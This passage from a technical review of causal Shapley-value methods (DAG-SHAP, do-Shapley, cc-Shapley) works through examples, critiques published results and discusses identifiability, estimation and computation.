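| DAG-SHAP | (1, 5) | (0.83, 1.67) |

DAG-SHAP and root-cause weighting agree on Model A, where X1 acts only through X2. They differ on Model B because DAG-SHAP allows one order in which the arrow X1 → output comes last, and in that order the arrow gets 3.

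### The maximum of two features

Sun and colleagues argue for DAG-SHAP with a small example. X1 and the noise u2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, X2 = X1 + u2, and the output is Y = max(X1, X2). When x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the output is 2. They report symmetric causal values of (3/4, 5/4) and DAG-SHAP values of (3/2, 1/2). They conclude that the causal values are misleading, since x1 affects the output both directly and through X2 and should get more credit than x2.

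But the calculation mixes two baselines. It gives the empty coalition a value of 0, as if both features were 0, while every other coalition averages over the noise. The paper defines the baseline as the average prediction, E[Y] = 1, so the total credit to divide is 1, not 2.

Setting x1 = 1 gives an average output of 1.5, and setting x2 = 2 gives 2. The symmetric causal values are therefore

φ₁ = ½·(1.5 − 1) + ½·(2 − 2) = 1/4

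φ₂ = ½·(2 − 1) + ½·(2 − 1.5) = 3/4.

For DAG-SHAP, X1 → X2 has to come before X2 → Y, which leaves three orders.

| Order of the arrows | X1 → X2 | X1 → Y | X2 → Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2, X1 → Y, X2 → Y | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| X1 → X2, X2 → Y, X1 → Y | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| X1 → Y, X1 → X2, X2 → Y | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Average | 4/9 | 1/18 | 1/2 |

The third order begins by setting only X1 → Y. The model then receives x1 = 1 together with an ordinary X2, which lies between 0 and 2. The output is 1 plus any amount by which X2 exceeds 1, and that amount averages 1/6, so the coalition is worth 7/6. (The paper has 5/4, which would be correct if X2 were uniform between 0 and 2. The slip affects how X1's credit divides between its two arrows, but not the features' totals.)

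Adding the credit for X1's two arrows gives 4/9 + 1/18 = 1/2, so the DAG-SHAP values are (1/2, 1/2). They are equal because X2 is never smaller than X1, so the output is X2 = X1 + u2, and here X1 and u2 are each half a unit above their averages. Setting every baseline to zero, including the noise's, also gives a tie, (1, 1). The claim that x1 should get more than x2 came from mixing the baselines.

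The argument is partly right, because symmetric causal values do give x2 some credit for what it inherited from x1. But root-cause weighting also gives (1/2, 1/2), so the example is no reason to prefer DAG-SHAP to the simpler method.

A second example in the paper is meant to provide that reason. In it, X2 = X1·u2, the output is X1·X2, and both features are 1. Sun and colleagues report (1/2, 1/2) for root-cause weighting and (2/3, 1/3) for DAG-SHAP, and they consider x1 evidently more important. If we average throughout, so that the baseline is the average output of 1/6, root-cause weighting gives (1/3, 1/2) and DAG-SHAP gives (5/12, 5/12). DAG-SHAP raises x1's share, as intended, but only to equal x2's. If the baseline is zero for everything, DAG-SHAP gives (1/3, 2/3), so x2 gets the larger share.

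### The experiments

Sun and colleagues tested DAG-SHAP on three datasets, each with a neural network and with XGBoost:

- a synthetic dataset in which X1 and X2 are uniform between 0 and 10, X3 and X4 each equal X1 + X2 plus noise of their own, and the target is X1·X3 + X2·X4
- census records, with six features and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000
- Griliches76, a dataset on US wages, with IQ, education and years in the current job as features and the logarithm of weekly income as the target.

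They compared each method with a benchmark and reported the mean absolute error.

| Data and model | DAG-SHAP | Marginal | Conditional | Symmetric causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, neural network | 6.84 | 19.80 | 31.02 | 58.75 | 78.92 |
| Synthetic, XGBoost | 4.21 | 21.30 | 32.15 | 33.98 | 94.09 |
| Census, neural network | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Census, XGBoost | 0.40 | 0.59 | 1.59 | 0.52 | 2.11 |
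| Griliches76, neural network | 0.08 | 0.27 | 2.44 | 0.52 | 1.76 |
| Griliches76, XGBoost | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

DAG-SHAP has the smallest error every time. Some of the error comes from sampling, since each attribution used only 200 random orders. The researchers estimated the sampling error by repeating the sampling, and DAG-SHAP still had the smallest error after they subtracted it.

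The benchmark largely guarantees this result. It was built by splitting each feature that has several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, calculating asymmetric causal values for the copies, and adding them up. If every variable has exactly one outgoing arrow, ordering the variables is the same as ordering the arrows. The benchmark is therefore equivalent to DAG-SHAP, and the errors measure how far each method is from DAG-SHAP. They show that the sampling program works and that the methods differ substantially in practice, but not which method is right. Asymmetric values have the largest error in five of the six rows, even though the benchmark consists of asymmetric values on a redrawn graph.

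The comparison also leaves out Shapley Flow and the recursive method. Sun and colleagues explain that every feature in their data has variation of its own, which they believe these methods can't handle.

### Four requirements and some replies

The theoretical case for DAG-SHAP is a table of four requirements that Sun and colleagues chose themselves:

- Causality: a feature's value depends on its causal effect on the output, as measured by appropriate interventions, and not on correlations.
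- Efficiency: the features' values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.
- Externality: the calculation includes coalitions that contain all of a feature's descendants, so that the feature gets credit for working together with them.
- Exogeneity: a feature gets credit only for its own influence, and not for what it shares with other features.

According to the table, only DAG-SHAP meets all four. Marginal, conditional and symmetric causal values fail causality, and asymmetric values fail externality. Shapley Flow fails efficiency and exogeneity, and the recursive method meets only causality.

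The objection that only variables without causes can contribute anything is wrong about Shapley Flow as Wang and colleagues used it. They gave each feature a noise node in their experiments, and in Model A the arrow U → X2 carries exactly the 5 that X2 adds of its own. The objection is more justified against the recursive method, which averages over the noise unless someone adds it to the graph. Both methods satisfy efficiency on every cut. The features' scores fail to add up only if we count the same credit again at each step downstream, and a user who wants one total can add the credit on the arrows that leave X1 and U.

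Some of the passes in the table also seem to conflict with the definitions. The table lists marginal, conditional and symmetric causal values as passing exogeneity. But in Model A, x2's own influence is 5, and these methods give it 6, 5.5 and 5.5 respectively, which includes some or all of what it inherited from x1.

Heskes and colleagues could dispute the claim that their method fails causality, since every value in their calculation comes from an intervention. The dispute is over the word "appropriate". Sun and colleagues think it is incoherent to set x2 when its value partly depends on an x1 that we haven't set. This is an argument against adding effects before their causes, but someone can reject it if they want to know what would happen if x2 were set by other means. DAG-SHAP also relies on artificial situations. In the example with the maximum, the coalition worth 7/6 lets the model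 receive x1 = 1 with an X2 below 1, a combination that can never occur.

Asymmetric values fail externality because Frye and colleagues deliberately excluded orders that put effects before causes. DAG-SHAP satisfies it only partly. If X1 affects the output only through X2, then X1 → X2 must come before X2 → output, so no order credits X1 for its interaction with X2. The result is then the same as with root-cause weighting. The two methods differ only when a cause has another route to the output.

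DAG-SHAP also inherits a weakness that the four requirements don't cover. In the earlier XOR example with an output of 1, adding an arrow X1 → X2 of zero strength changes DAG-SHAP's values from (1/4, 1/4) to (1/6, 1/3), because X2 → output comes after X1 → output in two of the three permitted orders. This change is smaller than under root-cause weighting. Shapley Flow's credits, like symmetric causal values, don't change, provided the equation for X2 doesn't depend on X1. DAG-SHAP would fail a fifth requirement that adding an arrow with no effect should change nothing.

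## Do these values explain the model or the world?

Suppose a company's model predicts whether a customer will renew a subscription. One can use the Shapley formula to study three different things:

- why the program returned this number for these inputs
- how the customer's real circumstances led to that number, including by affecting each other
- what makes the customer renew.

Only the last of these concerns the real outcome, Y. The others concern the model's output, f(X). Marginal Shapley values describe how the model responds to its inputs, and causal Shapley values describe how the real features cause the model's output. Neither kind of value necessarily explains why customers renew.

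### A predictor that isn't a cause

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 such customers, so they knew the true effect of every feature. They trained an XGBoost model on eight features and explained it with SHAP. The most important features were the discount offered, the money spent on advertising to the customer, and the number of bugs the customer reported. Customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts were less likely to.

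In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes renewal slightly less likely. But people who need the product report more bugs and also renew more often, and the model had no data on need. Discounts slightly increase renewals, but the sales staff give the largest ones to customers who seem likely to leave. Advertising has no effect, but it goes to heavy users and people with a recent upgrade, who tend to renew anyway. The model had data on both usage and upgrades, but still relied on advertising because it combined information about both in a single variable.

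None of this matters if the company only wants to forecast its revenue. But if it wants to increase renewals, cutting discounts and buying more advertising would be a mistake.

The running example can show the difference in numbers. Let x1 be a customer's usage and x2 the advertising money spent on them, both relative to the average, with X1 → X2 as before. Suppose the customer's spending next year is Y = 4·X1 + noise, so advertising has no effect on it. An analyst who has only the advertising data will predict 2·x2 (Model A), because advertising of x2 suggests usage of 0.5·x2.

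For x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, the model predicts 6. The marginal values are (0, 6) and the causal values are (0.5, 5.5). But setting x1 = 1 raises the customer's expected spending from 0 to 4, and setting x2 = 3 doesn't change it. If we use expected spending as the value function, then v(1) = v(12) = 4 and v(∅) = v(2) = 0, so the Shapley values are (4, 0). These sum to 4 rather than 6 because the model's prediction for this customer is too high.

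If the analyst had also had the usage data, the best model would have been f = 4·x1, and all three versions would give (4, 0). More generally, causal Shapley values for the model equal those for the outcome when the model gives the true average of Y for every combination of features, no feature is an effect of Y, and no hidden variable affects both Y and a feature. Cheng and colleagues needed similar conditions to infer causes from a model. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* describes one use of the causal value function as estimating contributions to the true outcome, but without these conditions the function estimates contributions to the model's output.

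### do-Shapley values

To study the outcome itself, Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, replaced f(X) with Y:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].

The rest of the calculation is the same as for causal Shapley values. The results are called do-Shapley values, and the (4, 0) above is an example.

Jung and colleagues use the subscription example too. They call a model "accessible" if one can run it on any inputs and see the result. A company can do this with its program but not with its customers, so it has to infer E[Y | do(x_S)] from data and a causal graph. If Y is a model's output, do-Shapley values are the same as causal Shapley values. This may be why Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) treat the two names as synonyms in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, but f(X) and Y can differ greatly.

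do-Shapley values divide E[Y | do(x)] − E[Y], where x contains all the features. They don't divide the outcome that actually occurred. If 60% of customers renew, and 80% would renew with this customer's features, there is 0.2 to divide whether or not this customer renewed.

A feature gets zero if no chain of arrows leads from it to Y, as Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) prove in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*. In the subscription example, bug reports and advertising therefore get zero, however well they predict renewal.

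In a simulation, Jung and colleagues set Y = 3·V1 + 0.4·V2 + V3 + noise and ranked the three features by importance. On one of their causal graphs, the ranking from conditional Shapley values was close to the reverse of the ranking from the true do-Shapley values, with an average correlation of −0.74. The ranking from estimated do-Shapley values had a correlation of 0.8 with the true ranking.

### Four axioms for causal contributions

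Jung and colleagues justify the method with four axioms. They measure Y relative to its average, so that E[Y] = 0.

- Perfect assignment: the contributions add up to E[Y | do(x)].
- Causal irrelevance: a feature gets zero if setting it never changes the distribution of Y, whichever other features we also set.
- Causal symmetry: two features get equal contributions if setting either one always leads to the same distribution of Y, whichever of the remaining features we also set.
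- Causal approximation: for every coalition S, the contributions of its members should add up to roughly E[Y | do(x_S)].

The first three are causal versions of efficiency, the null-player property and symmetry. Causal approximation takes the place of linearity. It requires the contributions to minimise

Σ over S of ω(S) · [ E[Y | do(x_S)] − Σ over i in S of φᵢ ]²

for some positive, bounded weights ω(S). In other words, the contributions are a weighted least-squares fit. We have up to 2ⁿ joint effects, one for each coalition, and we summarise them with n numbers that we are only allowed to add.

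Suppose that setting feature 1 raises the outcome by 2, setting feature 2 raises it by 4, and setting both raises it by 10. No pair of numbers, one for each feature, fits all three effects, because 2 + 4 is 6, not 10. The table shows how far three possible summaries miss these effects, with equal weights.

| Summary (φ₁, φ₂) | Error for feature 1 alone | Error for feature 2 alone | Error for both | Sum of squares |
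|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| (4, 6) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| (3.33, 5.33) | 1.33 | 1.33 | −1.33 | 5.33 |

The Shapley values, (4, 6), have the smallest error of all summaries that add up to 10. But (3.33, 5.33) fits better overall, and it adds up to only 8.67. No positive, bounded weights would make an unrestricted fit add up to 10 here, so causal approximation, as written, conflicts with perfect assignment. The axioms are compatible if we read it as choosing the best fit among summaries with the right total. With n features, the weights that then produce the Shapley values are

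ω(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Kernel SHAP uses the same weights. They are largest for coalitions that contain a single feature or all but one.

The least-squares reading also clarifies how to interpret a do-Shapley value. Witter and colleagues suggest that do-Shapley values support statements such as "Prescribing prednisone decreased reported pain by two marks". Such statements are exact if the effects of different features are additive. In the example above, however, feature 1 gets 4, but nobody who sets it would observe that effect, because setting it alone raises the outcome by 2 and setting it after feature 2 raises it by 6.

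Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only contributions that satisfy all four axioms. A least-squares fit is a linear function of the joint effects, so each contribution must be a weighted sum of them. Causal irrelevance turns this into a weighted sum of the changes in joint effect from adding feature i to a coalition. Causal symmetry makes the weights depend only on the size of the coalition, and perfect assignment then leaves only Shapley's weights.

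The paper stresses that its axioms, unlike Shapley's, don't take a value function as given. But every axiom describes what happens when we set features, so the do-operator is already built into them. If we replaced "setting" with "observing" throughout, the same argument would single out conditional Shapley values. The theorem shows how to summarise the effects of interventions, but the reason for studying interventions has to come from the question we want to answer.

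Causal symmetry is also open to dispute. In an example that Jung and colleagues use against intrinsic causal contributions, V1 affects V2, which affects Y. V1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability. V2 is 1 whenever V1 is, and otherwise has a 20% chance of being 1. Y equals V2 in 80% of cases. When both features are 1, setting either to 1 raises the probability that Y = 1 from 0.56 to 0.8, so each gets a do-Shapley value of 0.12. A version of the intrinsic contribution for single cases gives 0.27 to V1 and −0.03 to V2, since V2 is 1 only because of V1. (The paper prints different numbers, which don't follow from its equations.) Someone who wants to know where the outcome came from might well prefer the unequal split.

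### Effects that help to predict their causes

Doctors usually reason from effects to causes. For example, they infer diabetes from a blood test, though the test doesn't cause diabetes. do-Shapley values don't help explain such inferences, and Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley ("causal context Shapley") partly for these cases.

In the breakfast example mentioned earlier, 15% of patients have diabetes (Y = 1). Patients eat C grams of carbohydrates before the test, 60 on average with a standard deviation of 25, and their blood glucose is

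G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U,

where U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Consider a patient who ate 85 grams and has a reading of 140. The breakfast alone tells us nothing about diabetes, so the probability stays at 15%. The glucose reading alone raises it to 61%. If we know both, it is only 21%, because the large breakfast accounts for much of the high reading. The conditional Shapley values are

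φ_C = ½·(0.15 − 0.15) + ½·(0.21 − 0.61) = −0.20

φ_G = ½·(0.61 − 0.15) + ½·(0.21 − 0.15) = 0.26.

The negative value for the breakfast is an example of collider bias, because breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose. Statisticians have long called a feature like C a suppressor, because it improves a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Martin and Haufe treat suppression and collider bias as the same phenomenon.

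Their remedy is to observe the feature whose importance we want to know, but to set the features that serve as its context. The contribution of feature j to a coalition S becomes

E[Y | x_j, do(x_S)] − E[Y | do(x_S)],

and the usual Shapley weights average this over all coalitions without j.

To measure the contribution of the breakfast when glucose is the context, we set glucose to 140, perhaps with an infusion. This removes the arrows from breakfast and diabetes to glucose. The reading then carries no information about either, so the probability of diabetes is 15% whether or not we know what the patient ate. The breakfast contributes zero in both orders, and φ_C = 0. For glucose, the context is the breakfast. Nothing in the graph affects what the patient eats, so setting C is the same as observing it, and φ_G is still 0.26.

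Martin and Haufe prove in general that a feature's cc-Shapley value is zero if the feature is unrelated to Y on its own, meaning that every path between them in the causal graph is blocked when we know nothing else. Setting other features only removes arrows from the graph, so it can't open a path. The theorem doesn't imply that a feature with a nonzero value is a cause of Y.

Because j is treated differently from its context, the contributions are no longer differences in a single value function v(S), so efficiency can fail. Here the cc-Shapley values add up to 0.26, but the patient's probability of diabetes is only 0.06 above average. A doctor who saw only these values could not tell that the high reading is mostly harmless.

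### Is zero the wrong answer?

The table gives the results of several methods for this patient. Some of the methods explain a model, which is assumed to return the exact probability of diabetes given C and G.

| Method | Breakfast | Glucose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, for the model | −0.28 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Symmetric causal, for the model | −0.26 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Conditional | −0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
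| Root-cause weighting, conditional | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |

do-Shapley values are zero because neither eating breakfast nor changing a glucose level gives anyone diabetes in this example. E[Y | do(x_S)] is 0.15 for every coalition. The intrinsic contributions of Janzing and colleagues are also zero, since the patient's diabetes doesn't depend on the noise in breakfast or glucose. Martin and Haufe conclude that these methods aren't usable in such cases. That is right if the aim is to find which measurements are informative, but zero is the correct answer for someone who wants to prevent diabetes. Jung and colleagues also assume from the outset that Y comes last in the causal order.

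Martin and Haufe also say that causal Shapley values "falsely indicate" a negative relevance for breakfast. This is a fair warning to anyone using the model to learn about diabetes, but the negative value correctly describes the model. An accurate model has to lower its estimate when a patient with a high reading has eaten a lot, and an explanation that left this out would make the model look worse than it is.

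### Associations that vanish or reverse

One could avoid collider bias more simply by looking at each feature alone, without any context. But this misses features that matter only together. In the earlier XOR example, neither feature is informative alone, so both would get zero. cc-Shapley gives each of them 1/4 when the output is 1, the same as the ordinary Shapley value. (Martin and Haufe illustrate the point with the product of two binary features, which doesn't quite work because each factor is informative by itself.)

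The researchers tested the method on 3,000 randomly generated linear causal models with eight features each. For each model, they compared how strongly X1 predicted Y on its own, with X2 observed, and with X2 set. When X2 was connected to X1 and Y mainly as a collider, observing X2 usually changed the coefficient of X1 a lot, whereas setting X2 left it almost the same. For these tests, they used an algorithm that infers the graph from non-normal noise instead of giving the method the true graphs.

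In another simulation, a high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise two measures of blood sugar. Conditional Shapley values made a high BMI look protective. With three features, the value for BMI is

φ = ⅓·(alone) + ⅙·(given glucose) + ⅙·(given average sugar) + ⅓·(given both).

BMI alone had a positive association with diabetes, but the terms with observed blood sugar were negative enough to reverse the sign. Setting someone's blood sugar changes neither their BMI nor whether they have diabetes, so with cc-Shapley all four terms are equal, and the value for BMI is just its positive association with diabetes. BMI has no causes in the graph, so its do-Shapley value would be the same here, but the do-Shapley values for both blood measures would be zero.

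The one real dataset contains measurements of proteins in cells, with a causal graph from earlier experiments. Martin and Haufe used eight proteins, each sorted into three levels, and predicted the level of one of them, PKA, from the other seven. They reported three in detail:

- Jnk had a similar pattern whichever method they used.
- PKC had a slight positive association with PKA on its own. Its conditional values were mixed or even negative, but its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive.
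- P38 got negative conditional values for many cases with high levels, which didn't match its association with PKA when considered alone.

The pattern fits the theory, because the graph connects PKC and P38 to PKA through several colliders. It is weaker evidence that cc-Shapley gives the right answer, because nobody knows the correct importance of these proteins, and the comparison relies on agreement with single-feature associations, which cc-Shapley favours by design. The researchers also calculated the values for 10,000 cases drawn from a causal model they had fitted to the measurements, rather than for the measured cells. So the experiment shows that the choice of method can change the sign of an association in a realistic setting, but not which sign is correct.

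### Matching the value function to the question

Although cc-Shapley uses the do-operator, it doesn't measure what happens if someone changes a feature. For the customer with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, whose spending depends only on usage, cc-Shapley gives advertising a value of 3. Learning that advertising is 3 raises expected spending by 6 when we know nothing else, because it suggests high usage. It adds nothing once we set usage to 1, so advertising's value is the average of 6 and 0. Advertising can help forecast spending, but a manager who bought more of it would waste the money.

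The slogan "true to the data" blurs the same distinction. Chen and colleagues used conditional values to look for genes that determine a drug response, which is a causal question. Their shortlist may be useful for laboratory tests, but it will include correlated genes that have no effect on the response.

The table matches each question to a value function and gives the results for this customer. Model A predicts spending of 6, but the true expected spending is 4.

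| Question | What to calculate | Name | Usage, advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the program respond to these inputs? | E[f(x_S, X_R)] | Marginal | (0, 6) |
| How do the real features bring about the program's output? | E[f(X) \| do(x_S)] | Causal | (0.5, 5.5) |
| How do the real features bring about the outcome? | E[Y \| do(x_S)] | do-Shapley | (4, 0) |
| How much does learning each feature change the best prediction of the outcome? | E[Y \| x_S] | Conditional, for Y | (1, 3) |
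| How informative is a feature about the outcome, without links created by observing other features? | E[Y \| x_j, do(x_S)] − E[Y \| do(x_S)] | cc-Shapley | (4, 3) |

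## Can the values be computed, and what if the graph is uncertain?

Two obstacles remain even after the value function is chosen and the causal graph is known. First, the Shapley formula requires a value v(S) for every coalition S of features, and twenty features form 2²⁰ coalitions, or about a million. Second, for causal and do-Shapley values, each v(S) is the result of an intervention that perhaps nobody has carried out, and the data may not determine that result.

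### Which effects can the data determine?

Witter and colleagues give a simple case in which the data can't determine the do-Shapley value. Let X equal a hidden variable U that averages 0. In one world, Y = X − U + noise, and in another, Y is only the noise. X and U always cancel in the first world, so both worlds produce the same data. But setting X = 3 doesn't change U, so it raises the average of Y to 3 in the first world and has no effect on Y in the second. The do-Shapley value of X is therefore either 3 or 0, and more data wouldn't show which.

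The ID algorithm, which Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl published in 2006, determines from a graph whether an effect is identifiable. Running it for every coalition would take far too long, so Jung and colleagues found a quicker test. They proved that all do-Shapley values are identifiable if no path made up entirely of hidden common causes links a feature to one of its direct effects. Checking this takes time proportional to n³. In the example above, U links X to its direct effect Y, so the condition fails.

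The formulas simplify in two cases. If there are no hidden common causes, one draws the missing features in causal order, as for causal Shapley values, and averages E[Y | x_S, X_R] over the draws. If the features don't affect each other and share hidden causes only with each other, one can draw the missing features from their ordinary joint distribution. This gives the marginal value function, with a regression for Y in place of the model f.

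The condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose that X affects Y and W affects nothing, but one hidden variable affects both X and W, and another affects both W and Y. The condition fails because the hidden causes form a path from X to its direct effect Y. But W is a collider that blocks this path, so Y has the same distribution whether X is set to a value or observed at it. Setting W has no effect, so every v(S) is identifiable.

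Witter and colleagues proved in 2026 that every v(S) is identifiable if and only if v(S) is identifiable whenever S is a single feature. With 20 features, this means running the ID algorithm 20 times instead of about a million. The proof uses hedges, which are structures of features and hidden common causes that make an effect unidentifiable. Any hedge that prevents identifying the effect of a joint intervention also prevents identifying the effect of setting some single feature. Before this result, Parafita and colleagues had suggested testing each coalition when the calculation reached it, so one failure could waste hours of computation.

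The theorem as printed goes further and requires every single-feature effect to be identifiable before any one feature's do-Shapley value is. That is too strict. Suppose that a lottery offers people a place in a job-training programme (X1), that the offer affects who enrols (X2), and that only enrolling affects whether they find work (Y). Unrecorded motivation affects both enrolment and employment, so v(2) isn't identifiable. But the offer makes no difference once we set enrolment, so v(12) = v(2), and the unknown values cancel:

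φ₁ = ½·[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½·[v(12) − v(2)] = ½·[v(1) − v(∅)].

The lottery makes v(1) easy to estimate, so an analyst can report a value for the offer. Getting a value for enrolment requires assumptions beyond the graph.

### Three ways to estimate an effect

Even with a formula, an analyst still has to estimate its value from a limited sample. Jung and colleagues offer three estimators, which can be illustrated with a version of the training example in which motivation is recorded. Suppose that half of the population is motivated, and that 80% of motivated people enrol, compared with 20% of the others. Among those who enrol, 90% of the motivated and 50% of the others find work. If everyone enrolled, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% would find work. Among actual participants, 82% find work, because four in five of them are motivated.

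- The regression estimator predicts the outcome for each level of motivation, 0.9 and 0.5, and averages the predictions over the whole population.
- The weighting estimator uses only the participants and divides each one's outcome by their probability of enrolling. Motivated participants, 40% of the population, get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the other participants, 10% of the population, get 1/0.2 = 5. The result is 0.4 × 1.25 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.7.
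- The doubly robust estimator starts from the regression estimate and adds the weighted average of the regression's errors.

If the regression omits motivation and predicts 0.82 for everyone, the doubly robust estimator adds 0.4 × 1.25 × (0.9 − 0.82) + 0.1 × 5 × (0.5 − 0.82) = −0.12, which brings the answer back to 0.7. If the regression is right but the weights are wrong, the regression's errors average zero at each level of motivation, so the correction is zero and the answer stays at 0.7. The estimator goes wrong only if the regression and the weights are both wrong. For a coalition of several features, the estimator repeats these steps in causal order and multiplies the weights.

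Jung and colleagues tested the three estimators on synthetic data with three features and samples of 100 to 1,000 cases. The estimators did about equally well when the fitted models were correct. When the researchers added errors that shrank slowly as the sample grew, the doubly robust estimator was the most accurate. It also converged to the true values when they deliberately misspecified either the regression or the weights.

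Weighting becomes harder with more than three features. If each of five features has a 20% chance of taking its actual value, a matching case gets a weight of 5⁵ = 3,125, and a few cases can determine the estimate. The method also assumes discrete features, because a continuous value may have no exact match in the data. Jung and colleagues developed their estimators only for the two special cases above, so a graph can pass the test for identifiability and still lack a ready-made estimator.

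### One model for every intervention

Parafita and colleagues fit one structural causal model that follows the given graph, for example with a neural network for each variable. To estimate v(S), they replace the equations for the features in S with constants, simulate many cases, and average Y. This avoids deriving a formula for each coalition.

If an effect is identifiable, the fitted equations don't have to be the true ones, because the graph and the observational distribution determine the effect. Every model with the right graph and distribution gives the same value. If the effect isn't identifiable, the simulation still returns a number, but it depends on arbitrary details of the fitted model. It therefore makes sense to check first whether the single-feature effects are identifiable.

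Parafita and colleagues compared four kinds of model on synthetic data over 30 repetitions. The models that fitted the distribution better gave more accurate do-Shapley values. A linear model did badly, while flexible neural models came close to the true values, even when a common cause of two variables was hidden. Parafita and colleagues didn't compare their approach with the estimators of Jung and colleagues, which would have needed manual work for each coalition. Their approach has no doubly robust guarantee, and an error in one equation can spread to everything downstream.

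A fitted model can also help to explain an outcome that actually occurred. do-Shapley values explain only the expected outcome, but Parafita and colleagues show that the noise in Y can be treated as an extra player. If this noise is added to the effect of Y's direct causes, and no hidden variable affects both Y and a feature, the noise's share is the actual outcome minus the expected one, and the features' shares don't change. For example, the customer in the previous section had expected spending of 4, so if they actually spent 7, the noise's share would be 3.

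### Coalitions that share a value

Many coalitions are redundant. If the features in S already block every path from another feature to Y, setting that feature as well doesn't change the coalition's value. Suppose education affects income, income affects debts, and only debts directly affect whether an applicant repays a loan. The three features form eight coalitions, but these have only four different values.

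| Value | Coalitions that share it |
|---|---|
| v(∅) | ∅ |
| v(education) | {education} |
| v(income) | {income}, {education, income} |
| v(debts) | {debts}, {education, debts}, {income, debts}, {education, income, debts} |

The smallest coalition in each row is an irreducible set, which means that each of its members has a path to Y that avoids the other members. Writing E, I and D for the three features, the Shapley formula simplifies to

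φ_E = ⅓·v(E) − ⅓·v(∅)

φ_I = ½·v(I) − ⅙·v(E) − ⅓·v(∅)

φ_D = v(D) − ½·v(I) − ⅙·v(E) − ⅓·v(∅).

Education gets a third of its total effect, because it adds something only when it comes first. In a chain of n features, the root cause would get 1/n of its total effect.

Witter and colleagues use this redundancy to calculate do-Shapley values exactly. Their algorithm starts with all the features, deletes the arrows that enter them, and finds the features that can still reach Y. Here, only debts can, so {debts} is the irreducible set. The algorithm then removes debts and repeats the step with education and income, which gives {income}. Removing income leaves {education}, and removing education leaves the empty set. If an irreducible set has several members, the algorithm removes each one separately and repeats the step on each resulting set. Witter and colleagues prove that this finds every irreducible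 set without checking every coalition.

The running time is proportional to r·(n + e + T), where r is the number of irreducible sets, n is the number of features, e is the number of arrows, and T is the time to calculate one value of v. The paper gives a range for r from n to 2ⁿ, although a chain has n + 1 irreducible sets, counting the empty set. A chain of 20 features therefore needs 21 values of v instead of about a million. The number of irreducible sets is 2ⁿ when every feature has its own arrow to Y.

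This limits the benefit for explaining a model, because every input that the model uses has a direct arrow to its output. If the model uses all the features, no coalition is redundant. More coalitions are redundant when explaining a real outcome with few direct causes. Witter and colleagues learned causal graphs from 156 datasets and found that r was often well below 2ⁿ, but they chose datasets small enough to compute the value of every coalition as a check.

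Parafita and colleagues had already used a simpler version, which reduces each sampled coalition to its irreducible set and checks whether that set's value is already known. In random graphs of up to 20 features, where each possible arrow had a 10% chance of appearing, this eventually avoided about 90% of the calculations. With 100 features and 1,000 random orders, it only shortened the run from 26 minutes to 21, because few of the sampled coalitions shared a value.

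When r is too large for an exact answer, Witter and colleagues choose coalitions that are sure to have different values and pass the results to an existing estimator. They tried this with LeverageSHAP and RegressionMSR. The table shows the median relative squared error, with the number of values calculated given as a percentage of r.

| Values calculated | LeverageSHAP, usual sampling | LeverageSHAP, targeted sampling | RegressionMSR, usual sampling | RegressionMSR, targeted sampling |
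|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0082 | 0.0098 | 0.0079 | 0.00038 |
| 50% | 0.0019 | 0.0048 | 0.00088 | 0.000011 |
| 75% | 0.00048 | 0.00099 | 0.00014 | 0.0000006 |
| 100% | 0.00024 | below 10⁻²⁸ | 0.0000044 | below 10⁻¹² |

With RegressionMSR, targeted sampling reduced the median error about 20-fold at the smallest budget and almost 250-fold at 75%, while the mean error fell roughly six- to ninefold. With LeverageSHAP, targeted sampling made the median error worse until it covered every irreducible set. So only one of the paper's estimators consistently does better, contrary to the paper's claim. All these errors are relative to the exact values for a learned causal model, so they measure the accuracy of the calculation, not of the graph.

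### What the software asks for

*shapr* does most of the computation for a model's causal Shapley values. The user supplies the model and its training data, along with a partial causal order and confounding labels of the kind Heskes and colleagues proposed.

Heskes and colleagues' program, CauSHAPley, could only treat the features as jointly normal, which made the seasonal values in their bike study doubtful. According to its documentation, shapr can calculate causal values with seven ways of simulating the missing features, including decision trees and a neural network, though the one that treats the features as independent is not recommended. It can also use fewer coalitions. Jullum and colleagues report that sampling coalitions in complementary pairs and correcting their weights matches the accuracy of standard Kernel SHAP with 5% to 50% of the coalitions.

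Better estimates of the distributions don't correct a wrong causal order. If a user wrongly puts income before education, the explanation will be wrong however accurately *shapr* simulates the effect of income on education.

### Graphs that data can't tell apart

Analysts who don't know the order can try to learn it from data. The best-known method is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with a line between every pair of variables, then removes the line between any two that are independent or become independent given some of the others. Finally, it looks for colliders. If A and C are independent but become dependent given B, the arrows must run A → B ← C.

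Other arrows usually remain undetermined. Suppose that education and debts are correlated but become independent once we know income. Three graphs fit this pattern:

- education → income → debts
- education ← income ← debts
- education ← income → debts.

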